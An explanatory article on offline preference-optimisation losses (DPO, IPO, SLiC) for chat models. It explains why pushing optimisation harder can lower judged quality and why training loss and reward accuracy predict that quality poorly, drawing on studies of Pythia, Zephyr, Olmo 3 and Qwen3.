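# Offline preference losses and judged chat quality: why optimising harder can make a model worse

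## Preference pairs, the losses built on them, and how chat models are judged

Offline preference optimisation methods tune a language model on a fixed collection of comparisons. Each comparison, or preference pair, contains a prompt, a chosen response that a human rater or another model preferred, and a rejected response. Training lowers a loss function over these pairs without generating new text from the model, and people usually like the tuned model's answers better than its earlier ones. The best-known of these methods, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), appeared in May 2023. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert recalls that practitioners needed until about that autumn to find data and settings that worked. Openly released chat models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted much research into variants. By 2026 the methods had become one stage among several.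 *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines that combine them with supervised training, reinforcement learning and distillation.

Lowering the loss can produce a model whose answers judges, human or machine, like less. The loss is also a poor guide to which checkpoint, or saved version of the model from a training run, is best. Explaining how this can happen takes some mathematics, but nothing beyond logarithms and averages.

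### From a pre-trained model to a set of pairs

A chat model starts as a pre-trained model, which has learnt to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Engineers then train it on prompts paired with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They freeze a copy of the result as the reference model, and all later changes in preference training are measured against it. Because a language model writes one token at a time, the probability it gives to a whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so a long response usually has a much lower log-probability than a short one.

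*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out a recipe in which the reference model writes two responses to each prompt and human raters pick the better one. Few people follow it exactly, because public collections of pairs already exist and new ratings cost money. One collection used in the DPO experiments, from the AI company Anthropic, holds 170,000 dialogues that each end in two responses by an unidentified model. In such cases, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses alone and use it as the reference, which narrows the gap between the model that wrote the data and the model in training. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, also found that feedback gathered for one model could improve another. Being able to reuse data is a large part of the appeal of offline methods, but it also means that the responses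 in the data may look quite unlike anything the model in training would write.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward objective

A preference pair records which response won and leaves out by how much. To get from wins to a scale of quality, most of the literature uses a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

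P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, and the derivation of DPO relies on this. The model also places all responses to a prompt on a single scale, so it cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

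Before DPO the usual route was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers fitted a separate network, the reward model, to the pairs by means of the Bradley-Terry formula. They then had the language model write responses, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted the language model so as to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

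This objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]. The denominator is the reference probability, reweighted by reward. It does not add up to 1 over all responses, so one divides it by its sum, Z(x), and it becomes a proper probability distribution. What remains is the KL divergence between π and that distribution, less log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best model is therefore

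π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

With a smaller β, the same difference in reward moves the optimal model further from the reference model. Suppose one response has a reward 0.2 higher than another. At β = 0.1, the optimal model multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the higher-reward response rather than the other by exp(2), about 7. At β = 0.05, it multiplies them by exp(4), about 55.

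### The DPO loss

Nobody can compute Z(x), since it is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference of two rewards, so the term cancels. The probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one now depends only on the two language models. It remains to put the model in training in the place of the unknown optimum and to ask for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. For a single pair that means minimising

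−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

The implicit reward of a response is β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The margin, written z below, is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Computing the loss doesn't require a reward model or any text generated by the model being trained. In Lambert's lecture, the computation takes four lines of code.

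Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response in a pair a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one, which is shorter, −80. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 = 0.693. Every DPO run starts at this loss, whatever the data. Later in training, the log-probabilities have moved to −118 and −98. The log-ratio is now +2 for the chosen response and −18 for the rejected one, so the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 18) = 2 and the loss is 0.127. The chosen response has become about 7 times more probable and the rejected one about 66 million times less probable, which over a response of 200 tokens amounts to making each token about 9% less likely. Nine-tenths of the margin came from the rejected response, and the loss would be the same if both log-ratios were 10 lower, with the chosen response less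 probable than at the start.

Each gradient step on the loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight of σ(−z). This weight is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2. Pairs that the model already orders well therefore count for less, though their weight never reaches zero.

### IPO, SLiC and the general form

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, observed that DPO treats each pair as a problem in binary classification, and that other classification losses would serve as well. The general form is the average of g(z) over the pairs, where z is the margin and g a convex function. Three choices matter most:

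- DPO: g(z) = −log σ(z), the logistic loss;
- IPO (Identity Preference Optimization): g(z) = (z − 1)², a squared loss;
- SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration): g(z) = max(0, 1 − z), a hinge loss.

| Margin z | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.313 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 9 | 0 |

The rows for margins above 1 show how the losses differ. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin widens, by smaller and smaller amounts, and no finite margin minimises it. The SLiC loss stays flat once the margin reaches 1. The IPO loss rises, which pulls the margin back. For the pair worked out above, which has a margin of 2, the IPO loss is as high as it was before training began. Tang and colleagues explain that when chosen and rejected responses are cleanly separable, the logistic loss drives the margin towards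 infinity, while a hinge or squared loss restrains it.

Papers write these losses with different constants, which makes their values of β hard to compare. The convention here follows *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), which tests all three losses side by side and calls the whole family "direct alignment algorithms". The original IPO loss, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives it, has a coefficient τ and pushes the difference between the two log-ratios towards 1/(2τ). In the form above, the target is 1/β, so β corresponds to 2τ. Setting β = 0.1 therefore gives a target of 10, while τ = 0.1 gives 5. Unlike DPO, IPO is derived from the probability of beating a fixed competitor, without the Bradley-Terry assumption. The original SLiC also includes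 a supervised learning term, which Tang and colleagues leave out.

### What a training run records

Practitioners training with one of these losses track a few metrics, ideally on held-out pairs as well as training pairs. The loss and the margin are averages over pairs. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, meaning that the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Most training code also records the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately, because the margin alone doesn't show which of them changed.

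Reward accuracy is based on how the trained model's probability for each response compares with the reference model's, so it does not show which response the trained model gives a higher probability. Ranking accuracy measures this directly, as the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher probability. The pair in the worked example counts as correct for reward accuracy, with a margin of +2, but as wrong for ranking accuracy, because the chosen response has a log-probability of −118 and the rejected one −98. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, the ranking stays wrong even when the IPO loss is exactly zero. In the example, the reference model favours the rejected response by 40, and IPO at β = 0.1 would close the gap by only 10.

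The last common measurement is the KL divergence from the reference model. All the others are computed from the probabilities the model assigns to stored responses. The KL divergence is defined as an average over responses the trained model writes, so estimating it properly requires sampling from that model, though it doesn't require a judge. Rafailov and colleagues sampled every 100 training steps in one of their 2023 experiments.

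### How evaluators score a chat model

To evaluate a chat model, researchers give it prompts it has not trained on, and a judge compares each response with one from a fixed competitor. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the model wins. The judge may be a person, but since 2023 it has more often been a strong language model, called an LLM judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. LLM judges also have biases, including favouring longer responses.

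A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the competitor and the prompts. In the original DPO experiments, GPT-4 preferred a tuned model's summaries of Reddit posts to the reference summaries in about 61% of comparisons. When the same model summarised news articles, it won 36% of comparisons with that dataset's own summaries. Win rates are also imprecise when the sample is small. In their 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues drew responses to 256 held-out posts and had GPT-4 Turbo judge them, with the order of the two summaries flipped at random. For a win rate near one half, 256 comparisons give a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so two checkpoints whose win rates differ by 2 or 3 points may well be equally good.

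Three standard tests recur in the literature:

- AlpacaEval has an LLM judge compare a model's answers to a set of instructions with those of a baseline model. Because longer answers raised the score, its second version uses a regression to remove the effect of length, which lifted its rank correlation with the crowd-sourced Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, according to *RainbowPO* (2024).
- MT-Bench consists of multi-turn questions, and the judge usually gives each answer a mark out of ten.
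- Arena-Hard, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes it, takes 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena and has GPT-4 compare each answer with one from a different version of GPT-4. The judge first writes an answer of its own, as *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, and then analyses the two candidates.

Except for the KL divergence, the training metrics are based on the probabilities the model assigns to existing text, while the win rate is based on text the model generates. Either can therefore improve without the other.

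### Optimising harder, and over-optimisation

"Optimising harder" means lowering β, training for more steps or epochs (passes through the data), or raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The DPO paper's defaults are β = 0.1 and a learning rate of one millionth. The 2024 experiments used half that learning rate and one epoch of 92,000 pairs in batches of 128, or roughly 720 steps.

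Lowering β changes the loss itself, whereas more steps or a higher learning rate take the model further in minimising the same loss. At β = 0.1, the earlier pair whose log-ratios differ by 20 has a margin of 2, a loss of 0.127 and a weight in the gradient of 0.12. At β = 0.01, the same model has a margin of only 0.2 on that pair, a loss of 0.598 and a weight of 0.45, so the pair still affects training almost as much as at the start. The log-ratios would have to differ by 200 to bring the loss down to 0.127. (The gradient also carries a factor of β, which alone would slow training, but the usual optimisers rescale their steps and largely cancel it.) Loss values therefore can't be compared between runs with different β, even on the same data. A small β also lets the model move far from the reference model, and Lambert warns that a model with that freedom can over-optimise.

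Over-optimisation occurs when a model keeps improving on its training objective while its true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. As they optimised a language model against a learned reward model, its true quality first rose and then declined.

Human ratings would have cost too much for an experiment of this size, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. When they optimised against a smaller model, they tracked both its score and the gold score. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model and a and b are fitted constants.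 The gold score therefore rose, peaked and then fell as d increased. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence. It acted like stopping early, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning produced far more of it than picking the best of many samples did.

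DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it may still over-optimise. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues saw their dialogue model's win rate fall slightly late in training and asked whether over-optimisation was the cause.

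## How judged quality rises and then falls as optimisation is pushed

In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on this question. They trained dozens of models on the same preference pairs, allowed some to move much further from the reference model than others, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. As distance from the reference model increased, judged quality rose and then fell, much as Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Other groups have since seen the same pattern in newer models. The point at which quality starts to fall varies a lot, though, and in one of the best-known early chat models trained with DPO it seemed not to fall at all.

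### The 2024 experiment

Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of summaries that human raters had ranked. The models were from Pythia, an openly released family, and had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each went through supervised fine-tuning on the summarisation data and then one epoch of preference training. The researchers trained each model size with three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β, for a total of 63 runs, and saved four evenly spaced checkpoints during each run. GPT-4 Turbo compared each checkpoint's summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset.

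The KL divergence of a DPO run depends on β, the learning rate and the length of training, so an experimenter can't set it directly. In this experiment, a smaller β led to a larger divergence by the end of the epoch under all three losses. Plotting win rate against divergence therefore puts runs with different β on a common scale.

As the constraint loosened, the final models moved further from the reference model and won more comparisons, but past a certain KL divergence their win rate fell. A similar rise and fall occurred within single training runs. With a small β, the win rate peaked about a quarter of the way through the epoch, then fell as KL divergence kept growing.

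A quarter of the epoch is 23,000 pairs, or about 180 training steps. The learning rate warmed up over the first 150 of those steps, so these models peaked soon after it reached its full value, though with so few checkpoints the real peak may be somewhat earlier or later. The decline came in the middle of the first epoch, before any model had trained on the same preference pair twice, so overfitting to repeated examples can't explain it.

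DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and generally ended at a lower divergence for the same β, as expected from its squared loss. SLiC's similarity to DPO is harder to explain, since its hinge loss should also have made it less prone to over-optimisation. Perhaps many pairs never reached the margin of 1 at which that loss becomes flat. At β = 0.01, for instance, the two log-ratios would have to differ by 100 to reach it.

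Model size also mattered. At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from the reference than the larger models, had lower win rates and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9B model over-optimised less, and when trained with IPO it showed little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues were unable to train anything larger, so they could not test whether over-optimisation keeps decreasing with size.

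In an appendix they plotted the same quantities for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, trained on Anthropic's dialogue pairs with DPO and SLiC. The win rate again rose and then fell. This check changes the model, the data and the task together and leaves out IPO, but it shows that the pattern isn't limited to Pythia or to Reddit summaries. Answer length doesn't fully explain the pattern either, since a version of DPO with a length correction also over-optimised.

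The case for a rise and fall in judged quality depends on the pattern recurring across losses, sizes and values of β, because no single win rate from 256 comparisons is precise enough to establish it.

### The fitted curve

Rafailov and colleagues then took the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to gold reward scores and tried it on win rates:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are fitted constants, both positive. To find the peak, take the derivative, which is a − b log d − b, and set it to zero. This gives log d = a/b − 1, so the curve peaks at

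d = exp(a/b − 1)

The second derivative, −b/d, is negative, so this is a maximum. Substituting this value of d into the formula gives a peak height of b × exp(a/b − 1). With invented constants a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the peak is at d = exp(2), or about 7.4, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 55. Its height is 0.74.

The constants a and b stretch the curve without changing its shape. If u is the distance divided by its value at the peak, the gain as a share of the maximum is u(1 − log u), whatever a and b are. The table compares this with a quadratic in d that starts at zero and peaks in the same place.

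| Distance d (peak = 1) | KL divergence (peak = 1) | Gain, fitted formula | Gain, quadratic in d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0% | below zero |

If the formula holds, a model at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence already has 85% of the maximum gain. At four times the peak's divergence, it has lost well over a third of that gain, and at about 7.4 times, it has lost all of it.

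The evidence for the logarithm is weaker than the evidence for the general shape. Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in d fitted about as well, while a quadratic in the KL divergence had twice the error, probably because it rises too slowly at the start. Their data therefore support a single hump on the scale of d, but aren't enough to choose between the logarithm and the quadratic in d. The table shows that the gap between these two formulas is largest well beyond the peak, where few people would deliberately train.

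The formula is also slightly off at the origin, where it gives zero even though the reference model wins some comparisons before any preference training. One has to add a constant or ignore the region near d = 0. The curve also describes a set of runs after the fact, because locating the peak requires a and b, and estimating those reliably requires judged checkpoints from both sides of the peak.

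### The case of Zephyr

In *Zephyr* (October 2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues had reported what looks like the opposite. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. For the preference stage they used UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers scored by GPT-4. They took the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and a random one of the other three as the rejected response.

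After one epoch of DPO, the model ordered essentially all its training pairs correctly. Tunstall and colleagues took this as a sign of strong overfitting and were surprised that it didn't hurt performance on either of their chat benchmarks. They trained their best model for three epochs.

| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
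| Followed by 1 epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Followed by 3 epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

The AlpacaEval figures have standard errors of just over one percentage point, so the first epoch of DPO made no measurable difference on that test. The improvement came with the longer run. This suggests that stopping when training accuracy reached its ceiling would have been too early.

The same paper also reports that longer DPO training made the model worse when supervised fine-tuning had run for more than one epoch. How much preference training a model can undergo before it gets worse seems to depend on its state at the start, even when the data and the loss stay the same.

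### What could reconcile the two results

The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Tunstall and colleagues judged overfitting by reward accuracy on the training pairs. A model can reach 100% accuracy with tiny margins and still be close to the reference model. The paper reported no KL divergences, so we can't tell where Zephyr falls on the curve of judged quality against KL divergence. It may still have been on the rising side.

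The two experiments also differed in almost everything else.

| | Rafailov and colleagues | Tunstall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B | Mistral 7B |
| Task | Summaries of Reddit posts | Open-ended chat |
| Source of the rankings | Human raters | GPT-4 |
| β | Seven values | 0.1 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.5 millionths | 0.5 millionths |
| Batch size | 128 | 32 |
| Length of DPO training | 1 epoch, about 720 steps | Up to 3 epochs, about 2,000 steps each |
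| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 |

β may explain the difference. Zephyr used the common default of 0.1, and the early peaks in the Reddit experiment came from the runs with the loosest constraints. The learning rate can't explain it because it was the same in both, and neither can the length of training, since Zephyr took about eight times as many steps.

The choice of judge may matter as much. GPT-4 ranked Zephyr's training data and then graded the finished model, so learning which answers GPT-4 favours would have helped the model in the test, even where human readers don't favour the same ones. In the Reddit experiment human raters ranked the data and GPT-4 did the judging, so a model could fit the rankings more closely without scoring better. Tunstall and colleagues list GPT-4's bias towards models distilled from it, and towards wordy answers, as a limitation. Their version of AlpacaEval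 also compared models with an old one, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which the fine-tuned model already beat in 86% of comparisons, so a model could lose some quality and still beat it easily.

The task could also play a part. The Pythia models had already trained on the one narrow task they had to do, while a chat model still has many weaknesses to correct after brief fine-tuning. This is a guess, and settling it would take an experiment that started from one set-up and moved to the other one factor at a time. Zephyr shows only that near-perfect accuracy on the training pairs doesn't prove a model has been optimised too far.

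### Later results on summarisation

Later experiments on Reddit-style summarisation agree with the 2024 result. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) trained models for two epochs with three random seeds and used a reward model instead of the LLM judge. The win rates of offline methods peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

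*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports a more severe fall. The experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on Reddit summaries for four epochs. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those of the reference model, which is the same model before preference training, so a 50% win rate would mean no change. DPO's win rate was already well below 50% in the second epoch, meaning GPT-4 judged the model worse than it was before preference training.

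Both papers propose a replacement for DPO, so their authors had a reason to look for settings where DPO does badly. They also returned to the task where the hump first appeared. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes humped curves as common across the whole family of offline losses, but it takes this claim from earlier work. Evidence from general chat training is more useful for judging how widely the result applies.

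### Data size in Olmo 3

Some of that evidence comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* made most of its preference pairs by having a strong model (Qwen3 32B) write the chosen response and a very weak one (Qwen3 0.6B) write the rejected one. It trained for one epoch, following the earlier Tülu 3 recipe, and varied the number of pairs. Because each pair was used only once, more pairs meant more training steps, so the comparison shows what happens as total optimisation grows.

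Scores on AlpacaEval rose until the training set reached roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then stopped improving or fell as more data was added. Scores on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, followed the same pattern. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had not levelled off when the other two began to drop. Initial experiments with GPT-ranked pairs showed similar trends.

Each ZebraLogic puzzle has a correct answer, so a judge's taste can't explain a drop there. The comparison with AIME shows that no single amount of preference training is best for a general-purpose model, which can be past its peak in chat while still improving in mathematics. The developers responded by tuning dataset size along with the learning rate. The final collections list about 200,000 prompts for the models that reason at length before answering and 260,000 for the ordinary chat models. Both are well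 above 100,000, so the turning point in the ablation isn't a general limit. It probably depends on the mix of data and the tasks developers care about.

At the settings the developers chose, DPO raised the 7B chat model's score on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval from 21.8 to 43.3, and the 32B model's from 42.2 to 69.7. But the two reasoning models' scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 77.9 to 75.9 at 7B and from 83.7 to 82.3 at 32B. The 32B chat model's safety score also fell, from 92.1 to 88.9. These losses are small compared with the gains, but they occurred even though the developers had carefully tuned the amount of training.

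### Learning rate and β in Qwen3

In October 2026, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues published a more controlled experiment, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the preference data from the Olmo 3 project, varying the learning rate and β together. They trained every size with the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 or 4 millionths) and β (0.01, 0.02 or 0.04), and most of the further settings extended the range of learning rates. LLM judges scored the models on four chat benchmarks, and seven others tested reasoning, truthfulness and instruction-following without a judge.

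For the 4B model, the best and worst choices of learning rate and β ended about 295 Elo points apart, with the same data and the same loss. That rating difference means the best model would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the fine-tuned starting model was 176 points, but the worst settings ended below that starting model. If the 176 points refer to the best setting, the worst lost about 120 points and would win only a third of comparisons with the starting model.

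The 4B model did best on the chat benchmarks with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, and on the seven other benchmarks with a rate five times as high. This resembles the Olmo 3 result, in which mathematics performance peaked with more preference training than chat performance did.

In both cases the best β was 0.01. When Mahadik and colleagues averaged results across all eleven benchmarks, 0.01 was also best at every model size, and it was the lowest value they tried. This is evidence against reading the 2024 experiment as showing that a small β is harmful in itself. In that experiment, Rafailov and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed while they varied β. When both can vary, the loose constraint that a small β imposes can work well if the learning rate suits it.

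Changing the dataset made the most striking difference. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine combinations on UltraFeedback, the collection used to train Zephyr, the preferred learning rate reversed, and the winning settings were at the top of the tested range. For the 8B and 14B models, the best combination on the Olmo data was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. This gives some support to the idea that Zephyr's training data helped it withstand three epochs.

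Run length is another, simpler possible explanation. Judging by the checkpoint numbers in the paper, a run on UltraFeedback lasted about 480 steps and a run on the Olmo data about 2,000. A model that takes a quarter as many steps can tolerate larger ones. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of run length from the effect of the pairs' content.

Among the Qwen3 models, the preferred learning rate for chat rose from 0.6B to 1.7B and then fell with each larger size up to 14B. This complicates the 2024 result, which suggested that larger models tolerate harder optimisation better. The nine combinations ranked similarly on chat quality among the 4B, 8B and 14B models, but the ranking tended to reverse between those and the two smallest. Choices based on experiments with a 1B model may therefore be poor ones for a large model, and the Pythia results may not predict how larger models behave.

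Bad settings usually did poorly from early in training. After 30% of training on the Olmo data, the ranking of settings across all benchmarks already correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size. But each setting had only one training run, so some of the differences between settings may be chance. The main results also compare settings without reference to KL divergence, so the runs can't be placed on the curve of rising and falling quality to check whether the worst ones had moved furthest from the starting model.

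### The gap at large scale

As of October 2026, no controlled study appears to have tracked judged quality against KL divergence over a range of β in a model with more than 14 billion parameters. The closest is an appendix to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open multimodal models. Its developers varied the learning rate, β and batch size for offline DPO, and they give results for a 70B model as averages over groups of skills. Such averages can hide the kind of split that Olmo 3's developers found, where chat quality was already falling while mathematics still improved.

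## Whether the loss and other training readings predict judged quality

Judging a checkpoint takes time and money, because someone has to sample answers from the model and have people or another model compare them. A training run produces the loss, the reward accuracy, the margin and the log-probabilities with little extra computation. If any of them tracked judged quality closely, developers could use it to choose a learning rate and β and to decide when to stop training. The published tests are discouraging, because several of these readings move with quality early in a run but keep moving in the same direction after the answers have begun to get worse.

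### Loss and reward accuracy in the 2024 experiment

Rafailov and colleagues measured the loss and the reward accuracy on held-out prompts in their summarisation experiment and plotted both against each checkpoint's win rate. For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but it came entirely from model size, because larger models both fitted the pairs better and wrote better summaries. IPO models of the same size showed no discernible relation between reward accuracy and win rate. The results for the loss were similar.

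The IPO result could easily mislead someone who plots models of several sizes together. If the 1B models do badly on both measures and the 6.9B models do well on both, the plot slopes upwards even when there is no trend within each size. A developer choosing between checkpoints has already settled on a size, so the overall slope doesn't help them choose.

Noise probably isn't the main reason for the missing correlation. Both measures used only 256 prompts, which weakens any measured correlation between them. But the same win rates were clearly related to KL divergence, so they were precise enough to show a strong pattern.

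A more likely reason is that quality rises and then falls as the model moves away from the reference model. On the fitted curve, a checkpoint at half the peak's distance from the reference model has about the same gain as one at 1.6 times the peak's distance. If both came from the same run, the more distant checkpoint would normally have the lower loss. A lower loss goes with better answers before the peak and worse answers after it, so the overall correlation can be near zero when a plot mixes checkpoints from both sides. The loss may therefore still be informative early in a run.

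### Comparing losses across β

The experiment also covered seven values of β, and DPO losses at different β are on different scales. The same is true of IPO and SLiC. For a model whose two log-ratios differ by 20, the losses are:

| Loss function | Loss at β = 0.04 | Loss at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.371 | 0.598 |
| IPO | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| SLiC | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both columns describe the same model, with the same win rate. Comparing checkpoints within one run avoids the problem.

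Reward accuracy depends only on whether the margin is positive, and multiplying the margin by a different β doesn't change its sign. The scale of the loss therefore can't explain why reward accuracy failed to predict win rate.

### Validation loss as a way to choose settings

In the most direct recent test, Mahadik and colleagues tried to choose the learning rate and β for their Qwen3 models by validation loss, the loss on held-out pairs. For each model size, they took the combination with the lowest validation loss and placed its benchmark results on a scale from 0 (the best combination) to 1 (the worst).

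Averaged over the five sizes, the choice scored 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the seven benchmarks that need no judge. A random choice would average about 0.5 if the results were spread evenly between best and worst. The 4B model's best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart, so half the range is almost 150 points, which is most of the 176 points that DPO added to the starting model.

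At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest validation loss was the worst for chat. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the rankings at that size depended heavily on the judge. Mahadik and colleagues had two LLM judges rank nine settings, and the two rankings correlated at −0.27 for the 0.6B model, compared with 0.90 or above for the larger models. Another judge might not have put the same setting last. Leaving out the 0.6B model lowers the average chat score from 0.62 to about 0.53, which is still no better than chance.

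The next table gives average rank correlations for each model size. In the last two columns, a positive number means settings with lower validation loss tended to do better.

| Qwen3 size | Chat benchmarks with each other | Validation loss with chat benchmarks | Validation loss with the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
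| 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.63 | 0.47 | −0.08 |

The chat benchmarks agreed with each other fairly well, so there was a common ranking to predict, but validation loss predicted it only weakly. The correlation was highest at 1.7B and 14B, though a developer couldn't have known that in advance. The other seven benchmarks hardly agreed with each other, so there was less of a common ranking to predict.

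Part of the failure may come from the scale problem. For a given difference in log-ratios, a larger β gives a lower DPO loss, so picking the lowest loss across the whole grid tends to favour larger values of β. Yet in Mahadik and colleagues' results, the setting with the best average across all eleven benchmarks always had the smallest β in the grid. To remove the effect of β, they also ranked the learning rates within each β, but the correlation between validation loss and the average score still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size.

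These last figures are rough, because each ranking covers only a few learning rates and chance alone could produce large correlations in either direction. They are consistent with a weak link between loss and quality at a fixed β, but hard to reconcile with a strong link at every size.

### Following a single run

Comparing checkpoints from one run removes differences in β, model size and data. Chen, Malladi and colleagues did this in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, using DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue pairs. At intervals they measured its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability. They also sampled 500 responses and had GPT-4 compare them with the reference model's.

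Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on both the training pairs and the held-out test pairs was still falling at that point.

This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model's loss on new data starts to rise as it fits its training data more closely. The standard remedy for overfitting is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Chen and colleagues plotted the run only up to that checkpoint, and the win rate had already peaked and begun to decline by then, so the remedy would have kept a model with a lower win rate than an earlier checkpoint.

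The 500 responses are further evidence against overfitting because they answered prompts from the training set, where an overfitted model should do well. The model wrote worse responses even to these prompts, although it had become better at ranking stored responses.

Ranking accuracy can also barely change while quality improves a lot. Chen and colleagues measured it for public Zephyr checkpoints on a set of pairs rated by several people, and found 41.5% before DPO and 42.1% after. (Both figures are below half partly because chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total probability. Corrected for length, they are 54.5% and 54.3%.) In the original Zephyr paper, three epochs of DPO raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.34. The public checkpoints may not be exactly the ones in that paper, but a developer watching ranking accuracy would have seen little sign of such an improvement.

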